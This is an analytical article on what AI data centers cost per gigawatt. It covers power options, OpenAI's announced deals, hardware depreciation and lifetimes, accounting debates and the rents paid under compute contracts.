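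At $2,000 per kilowatt, those 1.3 gigawatts would cost $2.6 billion. That price is a round assumption, set above Entergy's $1,400 because a builder in a hurry will probably pay more. At Entergy's price, the plant would cost $1.8 billion. The plant would therefore add 5% to 7% to Bernstein's $39.5 billion for a gigawatt of Vera Rubin, so on-site gas power can explain little of the difference between a $40 billion estimate and a $60 billion one. These figures exclude fuel, which is a running cost.

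### Paying to start sooner

Whether a private power plant is worth its price depends on how much the chips could earn in the time it takes to get a grid connection. In *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026) modeled a site with 100,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation H100 chips at locations across the continental US. They compared a grid connection, a gas plant with diesel backup, and solar panels with batteries. They counted both the cost of the energy and the rent the chips could have earned before the power came on, at $2.40 per chip per hour.

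In a model by Newkirk and colleagues, grid power was usually cheapest on energy cost alone. When they included the rent lost while waiting for power, solar with batteries was cheapest in 85% of locations, provided the site distributed the power as direct current, which avoids much of the conversion equipment. Solar's advantage was its assumed build time of two years, compared with four for gas and two and a half to five for the grid. When they cut the time for gas to three years, solar's share of locations fell to about 55%, and gas was cheapest in 35%.

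Solar power of this kind is expensive because the panels and batteries must power the site through its worst run of cloudy days. In the study's West Texas example, it costs 27 cents per kilowatt-hour. The direct-current design saves 6.2 cents per kilowatt-hour compared with alternating current, which the study values at $570 million over the life of the plant. Dividing the total saving by the saving per kilowatt-hour gives about 9.2 billion kilowatt-hours, after discounting future years. At 27 cents each, the lifetime cost is about $2.5 billion for a site designed to draw 131 megawatts, or $19 billion per gigawatt of facility power, in 2022 dollars. That includes upkeep and one replacement of the batteries, but most of it must be capital, since sunlight is free. A site powered this way would cost nearly 50% more than Bernstein's.

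Renting out 100,000 chips at $2.40 an hour each brings in $2.1 billion a year, or $16 billion per gigawatt. The solar plant would cost about $1.9 billion more over its life than grid electricity at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, but it would make up the difference if it let the chips start 11 months earlier. The gas plant's capital cost of $2.6 billion is about equal to the revenue a gigawatt of chips would lose in a two-month delay.

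This probably overstates the value of speed. In the model, the chips sit idle throughout the wait, but a developer who knows that the grid connection is years away can delay buying them. The developer then loses only the profit the chips would have made, which is smaller than the rent. The grid waits are also uncertain, because Newkirk and colleagues used the time new power plants wait to connect as a stand-in for the time data centers wait. If a site could get a grid connection in two years, as many of Turner & Townsend's respondents can, solar would save no time. Gigawatt sites may well wait longer than the projects in that survey, which would strengthen their case for on-site power.

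### Totals for single sites

In October 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence estimated the cost of a gigawatt in Abilene, Texas, at more than $30 billion. That is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per IT gigawatt and with most other estimates that add up component costs. It is evidence against a much lower cost, but it does little to show whether the cost is closer to $40 billion or $60 billion.

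Reported totals for other sites sometimes exclude the chips with no note of the omission. *How Much Does It Cost To Build A Data Center?* (Loynds, 2026) gives a reported cost of $7.3 billion for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin and Epoch's all-inclusive estimate of $24.1 billion. At Epoch's flat rate, $24.1 billion corresponds to about 630 megawatts of IT power. Dividing $7.3 billion by that capacity gives $11.5 billion per gigawatt, which is what a facility without IT hardware should cost. The match could be a coincidence, since Microsoft's plans for the site have grown over time, but $7.3 billion is unlikely to be the full cost of a working AI data center.

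The same article gives general prices of $10 million to $20 million per megawatt ($10 billion to $20 billion per gigawatt) for companies building "AI-optimized" data centers and $45 billion to $55 billion per gigawatt for the large cloud companies. Loynds presents these as the costs of different kinds of company, but the lower range almost certainly leaves out the hardware.

### OpenAI's deals

Many of the largest totals cited come from OpenAI's announcements. Dividing the dollars by the gigawatts in each gives $10 billion to $67 billion per gigawatt.

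| Announcement | Amount | Capacity | Per gigawatt | What the money is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate target, 2025 | $500 billion | 10 GW | $50 billion | Investment in data centers |
| Stargate sites named by September 2025 | over $400 billion | nearly 7 GW | at least $57 billion | Investment in data centers |
| Oracle agreement, 2025 | over $300 billion | 4.5 GW | $67 billion | About five years of payments for computing |
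| OpenAI's commitments, October 2025 | about $1.4 trillion | about 30 GW | $47 billion | "Total cost of ownership" over several years |
| Nvidia letter of intent, September 2025 | up to $100 billion | 10 GW | $10 billion | Investment in OpenAI itself |

Stargate, the data-center venture that OpenAI announced with SoftBank and Oracle in January 2025, has a planned cost of $50 billion per gigawatt. That figure is one round target divided by another, and it matches the low end of the $50 billion to $60 billion that Nvidia's Jensen Huang gave that August. The two figures may well come from the same source, since OpenAI planned to fill much of the capacity with Nvidia's hardware.

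The Oracle agreement is the clearest case of rent being mistaken for construction cost. OpenAI pays Oracle for computing as a service, at an average of about $13 billion per gigawatt per year. Those payments have to cover electricity, staff, interest and Oracle's profit as well as the site and its chips. Over five years, they come to $67 billion per gigawatt. If the site and its chips cost $40 billion per gigawatt, adding that to OpenAI's payments gives $107 billion, which counts the building and the chips twice.

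Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the company's $1.4 trillion figure as the total cost of ownership, which normally includes running costs. It should therefore be higher per gigawatt than a figure for construction alone, but it is lower than Stargate's. Some of the commitments behind it are agreements with chip suppliers and others are for complete computing services, so the average probably mixes gigawatts that include very different things. In February 2026 CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on computing by 2030, but without a matching number of gigawatts, that total can't be converted into a cost per gigawatt.

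Under the letter of intent, Nvidia would invest $100 billion in OpenAI in stages, as each gigawatt of Nvidia systems came into use. OpenAI could spend the money on data centers, including Nvidia hardware, so adding the $100 billion to the cost of those data centers would count it twice. Nvidia put $30 billion into OpenAI's funding round of February 2026, and Huang said the following month that the full $100 billion was probably not going to happen.

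### Portsmouth at two prices

The estimated cost of the 4.25-gigawatt Portsmouth site that OpenAI is to use depends mostly on which cost per gigawatt is applied. The site would cost $174 billion at Van Nieuwerburgh's $41 billion per gigawatt and $255 billion at Huang's $60 billion. The $81 billion difference is three times the budget for all the buildings at Hyperion.

Part of the difference could come from how capacity is measured. If Portsmouth's 4.25 gigawatts are IT power rather than facility power, Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate comes to about $49 billion per gigawatt, or $209 billion for the site, which narrows the gap by more than 40%.

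The cost also depends on the hardware generation. Van Nieuwerburgh priced Blackwell racks, but Portsmouth may open with Vera Rubin or later hardware. At the $40 billion per gigawatt that Colette Kress gave for Vera Rubin, Nvidia alone would receive $170 billion for 4.25 gigawatts. A total of $174 billion would then leave $4 billion for land, buildings, cooling and electrical equipment, which would cost about $55 billion at Hyperion's price.

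## How long the chips last, and what a gigawatt costs per year

Either price for Portsmouth covers only the first set of chips, and the buildings will outlast several sets. At Epoch AI's prices, a gigawatt of IT power costs $38 billion to open, including $26 billion for hardware. Replacing the hardware every five years means buying four sets over 20 years, which brings the total to $116 billion at constant prices. Two sites with the same all-in cost can therefore have very different long-run costs, depending on how much of it went to chips.

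### Turning capital into a yearly charge

To put chips and buildings on one footing, analysts multiply the cost of each by a capital recovery factor. This gives the equal yearly payment that returns the money with interest, as on a mortgage:

capital recovery factor = r(1 + r)^n ÷ ((1 + r)^n − 1)

Here r is the yearly return that lenders and shareholders require, and n is the number of years the asset lasts. At r = 0.09 and n = 5, the factor is 0.257. The owner of a $1 billion asset has to recover $257 million a year, compared with $200 million if investors required no return.

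Epoch AI applies the method to a typical US site with 1 gigawatt of IT power, using a factor of 0.24 for servers and networking and 0.13 for the facility. With Epoch's standard capital costs, that gives

$26 billion × 0.24 + $12 billion × 0.13 = $7.8 billion a year.

Electricity adds about $0.6 billion, at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour and an average load and PUE of 71% and 1.14, respectively. Epoch's total is $8.5 billion, which leaves only about $0.1 billion for maintenance, staff, taxes and water. That seems too little, so the yearly model probably uses slightly lower capital costs. Either way, hardware makes up nearly three-quarters of the yearly cost and electricity about 7%.

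The total rises to about $13 billion if the hardware lasts three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven. A required return of about 9%, a hardware life of five and a half years and a facility life of about 14 years would reproduce all of these results. Cutting the hardware life to three years adds about $4.5 billion a year, as much as raising the all-in cost from $38 billion to $60 billion. Raising the required return to 12% has a smaller effect, increasing the yearly capital charge from $7.8 billion to about $8.5 billion.

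Bernstein's June 2026 report put yearly depreciation at $7.9 billion per gigawatt, according to Bu (卜), plus $1.3 billion for electricity at a high price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. The depreciation figure is close to Epoch's $7.8 billion only by coincidence. Bernstein spread the whole $47 billion over six years, which is too short for the buildings and raises the yearly figure, but it left out the return on capital, which lowers it. Its gigawatt is also facility power. Applying Epoch's factors to Bernstein's costs gives $9.7 billion a year per facility gigawatt with the June costs and $8.1 billion with the October costs, both before electricity.

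### When a chip stops being worth running

A chip's physical life ends when it breaks. Its accounting life is the period over which its owner spreads its cost. Its economic life ends when it no longer earns more than it costs to run, counting as a cost the profit a newer chip could make from the same power.

Breakdowns seem to be rare. The newsletter article *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) traces a widely quoted failure rate of 9% a year to Meta's paper on its Llama 3 model. In 54 days of training on 16,384 H100 chips, Meta counted 220 interruptions from faulty chips or their memory. But after an interruption, the chip can often be restarted and used again. Better evidence comes from the Delta cluster at NCSA, a supercomputing center, where technicians replaced 0.36% of A100 chips and 0.82% of H100 chips a year. Over five years, the H100 rate would remove about 4% of a fleet, compared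 with more than a third at 9% a year.

Delta's H100 rate rests on two replacements in five months, too few to show what happens in the fifth year of heavy use. The longer record from Oak Ridge National Laboratory is more reassuring. Over five and a half years, only 0.4% of its 27,756 V100 chips, which were busy more than 80% of the time, had a double-bit memory error. Cloud companies have also kept offering old models for years. Google retired the P100 nine years after its launch, and Microsoft retired the V100 eight years after its launch, though chips bought later served for less time.

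Electricity alone rarely makes an old chip unprofitable. SemiAnalysis estimates that a gigawatt of GB300 hardware rents for about $12 billion a year, at $3 per chip per hour. Electricity costs $0.6 billion to $1.3 billion a year on Epoch's and Bernstein's figures, so rents could fall by almost 90% and still cover it.

A shortage of power can end a chip's economic life much sooner. By Bernstein's numbers, a gigawatt of Vera Rubin does 2.1 times as much computing as a gigawatt of Blackwell. If each unit of computing rents for the same price, replacing Blackwell on a full site raises income by 1.1 times the old rent, and the new hardware costs about $6.4 billion a year. Replacement therefore pays once the old chips earn more than about $6 billion a year per gigawatt. This means high rents shorten the life of old chips where power is the bottleneck, but lengthen it where new chips are the bottleneck.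 Bernstein expected operators to keep old chips running as long as possible during a shortage, but to consider retiring them where they could not build more sites.

### Rents, resale and loans

Rents for older chips have held up well in 2026. The infrastructure company Keel (2026) reports secondhand that H100 rents were still near 80% of their launch level early in the year. It also notes that Amazon raised the price of reserved blocks of Nvidia chips by 20% in July, its second increase since January. CoreWeave raised prices by about 25% across its chip types the same month. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that CoreWeave also renewed some A100 capacity for three years on terms typical of a one-year contract. The A100 came out in 2020, and a customer committing to it for three more years is better evidence of a long economic life than any failure rate, though this is a single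 contract signed during a shortage.

The shortage may not extend to small blocks of chips. Elon Musk wrote in November 2026 that rents were rising for large connected blocks but falling for those of fewer than about 5,000 chips, according to *Route 23, Ohio* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Older chips are more likely to be in small clusters, so their rents may already be lower than the averages suggest.

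Resale prices would be a more direct test, but SemiAnalysis finds no good reference for what a used chip is worth, since most rental deals are private. Lenders don't count on a long life, because they lose money if they overestimate that value. *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that equipment loans backed by the borrower run for 4.5 to 4.75 years.

### What the companies assume

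The large cloud companies used to spread the cost of servers over three or four years, and most now use five or six. The figures below for Amazon and Meta come from *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026), an accounting analysis. The others come from the venture capital firm Wing's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?*, which gives one range for three companies and is weaker evidence than those companies' own accounts.

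| Company | Accounting life of servers | Recent change |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 5 to 6 years | Raised from five to six in 2024; cut back to five for some equipment in 2025 |
| Meta | 5.5 years for most | Extended in early 2025 |
| Microsoft, Alphabet, Oracle | 4 to 6 years | All extended in recent years |
| CoreWeave | 6 years | – |

From July 2026, Microsoft also depreciates its data centers and offices over 25 years instead of 15. CFO Dive reported that Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, attributed the change to "our operating history and expected use of these assets". If all of Epoch's $12 billion facility cost counted as buildings, the change would cut yearly depreciation from $800 million to $480 million per gigawatt. Depreciating the hardware over six years instead of five would cut it by about $870 million. On its July 2026 earnings call, Microsoft (2026) said roughly two-thirds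 of its quarterly capital spending went to short-lived assets, mainly processors and AI chips.

### Are profits overstated?

A longer accounting life raises reported profit now by shifting depreciation to later years. Michael Burry, the investor who bet against US mortgages before 2008, has called the extensions "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". He estimates that the largest technology companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Critics often argue for a life of about three years. Using Epoch's figure of $26 billion of hardware per gigawatt, shortening the life from six years to three would double yearly depreciation from $4.3 billion to $8.7 billion.

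Critics also point out that Amazon shortened its useful-life estimate around the same time that Meta lengthened its own. Cooper replies that useful life is how long a particular company expects to use an asset, so two companies can honestly give different numbers for the same chip. A company that plans to sell after three years should also subtract the expected sale price from the cost it depreciates. Mistaken estimates also show up in a company's accounts. When Amazon cut its estimate, it also recorded about $920 million in charges on equipment it had decided to retire early.

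Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued in November 2026 that better software keeps old hardware productive for longer. That is probably true, but the accounting professor Shivaram Rajgopal points out in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) that a working chip doesn't prove that its owner spread the cost correctly or that the purchase earned enough. Failure rates are therefore weak support for the companies. They make it unlikely that most chips will burn out in three years, but that is only the crudest version of the critics' case. Rents are more relevant, and so far they favor the companies, but a shortage would keep rents high even if chips were losing value quickly by normal standards.

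The timing of depreciation charges may be a bigger problem than the number of years they cover. Companies usually charge the same amount each year, while a chip earns most when it is new. If its rent fell 20% a year for six years, it would earn 27% of its lifetime income in the first year, when straight-line depreciation charges only 17% of the cost. For a company whose fleet is mostly new, this overstates profits even if six years is the right lifetime. Zeoli makes this argument, though the H100's rents suggest that the effect is currently small. They have fallen to 80% of their launch level over about three years, or roughly 7% a year. At that pace, a chip would earn about 20% of its lifetime income in the first year.

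### IBM's $80 billion

Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, is much more pessimistic. He put the cost of filling a one-gigawatt data center at about $80 billion, according to a news article quoted by the Hacker News commenter kenjackson. Krishna also argues that the owner has to replace the equipment within about five years, and so has only that long to earn the money back.

Recovering Krishna's $80 billion in five years at a 9% return takes $20.6 billion a year, 2.6 times Epoch's capital charge of $7.8 billion. Almost all of the difference comes from Krishna's higher price. Epoch's figures imply that the hardware lasts about five and a half years, and shortening that to five would raise Epoch's charge only to $8.2 billion. The buildings would also outlast the chips, so their cost could be spread over more years. If hardware makes up the same share of Krishna's $80 billion as of Epoch's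 $38 billion, this lowers the $20.6 billion yearly charge to about $17 billion.

Krishna's five-year figure is thus close to normal accounting practice, but his $80 billion needs more support. It is within the $80 billion to $100 billion that Nvidia expects sites to cost "soon", but the only current figure near it is Huang's $60 billion, and then only if he meant facility power.

### What a gigawatt earns

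In October 2026 Huang said in Berlin that a gigawatt costs about $50 billion, less than the $60 billion he gave in August, and brings in $40 billion a year. At that rate, revenue would cover the cost of a site in 15 months, before running costs. Cape Fear Advisors compared the $40 billion with builders' contract disclosures and found that customers pay that rate only when they commit for a few months.

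| Length of commitment | Contract | Billions of dollars per gigawatt per year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 6 months | CoreWeave's short contracts | about 40 |
| 90 days' notice, after an initial period | SpaceX with Anthropic and Google (HSBC's estimate) | 22–50 |
| 3 years | Recent contracts of IREN, a data-center company | over 20 |
| 5 years | Nvidia renting from IREN | 18.2–18.7 |
| 5 years or more | Average for Nscale, a neocloud | 13.5 |
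| 5 years | Microsoft renting from IREN | 9.7 |

Contracts of five years or more therefore pay between a quarter and just under half of Huang's figure. OpenAI's agreement with Oracle, at about $13 billion a year, falls in the same range. Cape Fear calculated the five-year rates, mostly from company filings, by dividing contract values by capacity. The Microsoft figures are consistent with one another, since $9.7 million per megawatt per year on 200 megawatts comes to $9.7 billion over five years. That is 1.67 times the $5.8 billion that IREN is paying Dell for the servers.

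The gap is probably wider than the table shows, because Cape Fear takes Huang's gigawatt to be facility power, while most of the contract rates are per unit of IT power. IREN's sites have 1.6 megawatts of total capacity for each megawatt of IT power, an unusually high ratio. Its two five-year contracts pay about $6 billion and $11.5 billion a year per facility gigawatt, or 15% and 29% of Huang's $40 billion. The contracts in the table also differ in chips and customers as well as length, and rents rose during 2026.

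The Microsoft contract shows how thin the margin can be. IREN is spending $29 million per megawatt on servers and $14 million to $16 million per megawatt on the data center. With Epoch's factors and running costs, that comes to about $9.6 billion per gigawatt per year, almost exactly what Microsoft pays. If IREN had to recover the cost of the servers within the five-year contract, it would need about $10.1 billion. But IREN can borrow against a contract with Microsoft at about 7%, which lowers the cost to $9.5 billion. Most of any profit will have to come from revenue from the chips after the fifth year.

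At the other extreme, a rent of $40 billion a year is nearly five times Epoch's yearly cost. SemiAnalysis estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic can each earn over $100 billion a year per gigawatt by selling access to their models, which would be enough to afford such rents. CoreWeave has some of these short contracts, but it lost $49 million on $2.6 billion of revenue in a recent quarter, before paying $640 million in interest, according to *What Is the Point of the Neoclouds?* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Short contracts at the top price are evidently not yet a large part of its business.

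Economists at the Bank of Italy were more optimistic about new data centers as a whole. In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026), they estimated short payback periods at the rents and utilization of the time, but warned that frequent reinvestment and uncertain demand could become risks within a few years. Keel reported that AI sales outside China came to about $25 billion in the first quarter of 2026, against an estimated $21 billion of depreciation on data centers and chips. That estimate assumes the chips last six years. If most of the depreciation is on chips, a five-year life would raise it to nearly $25 billion and leave almost nothing for power, staff and interest.
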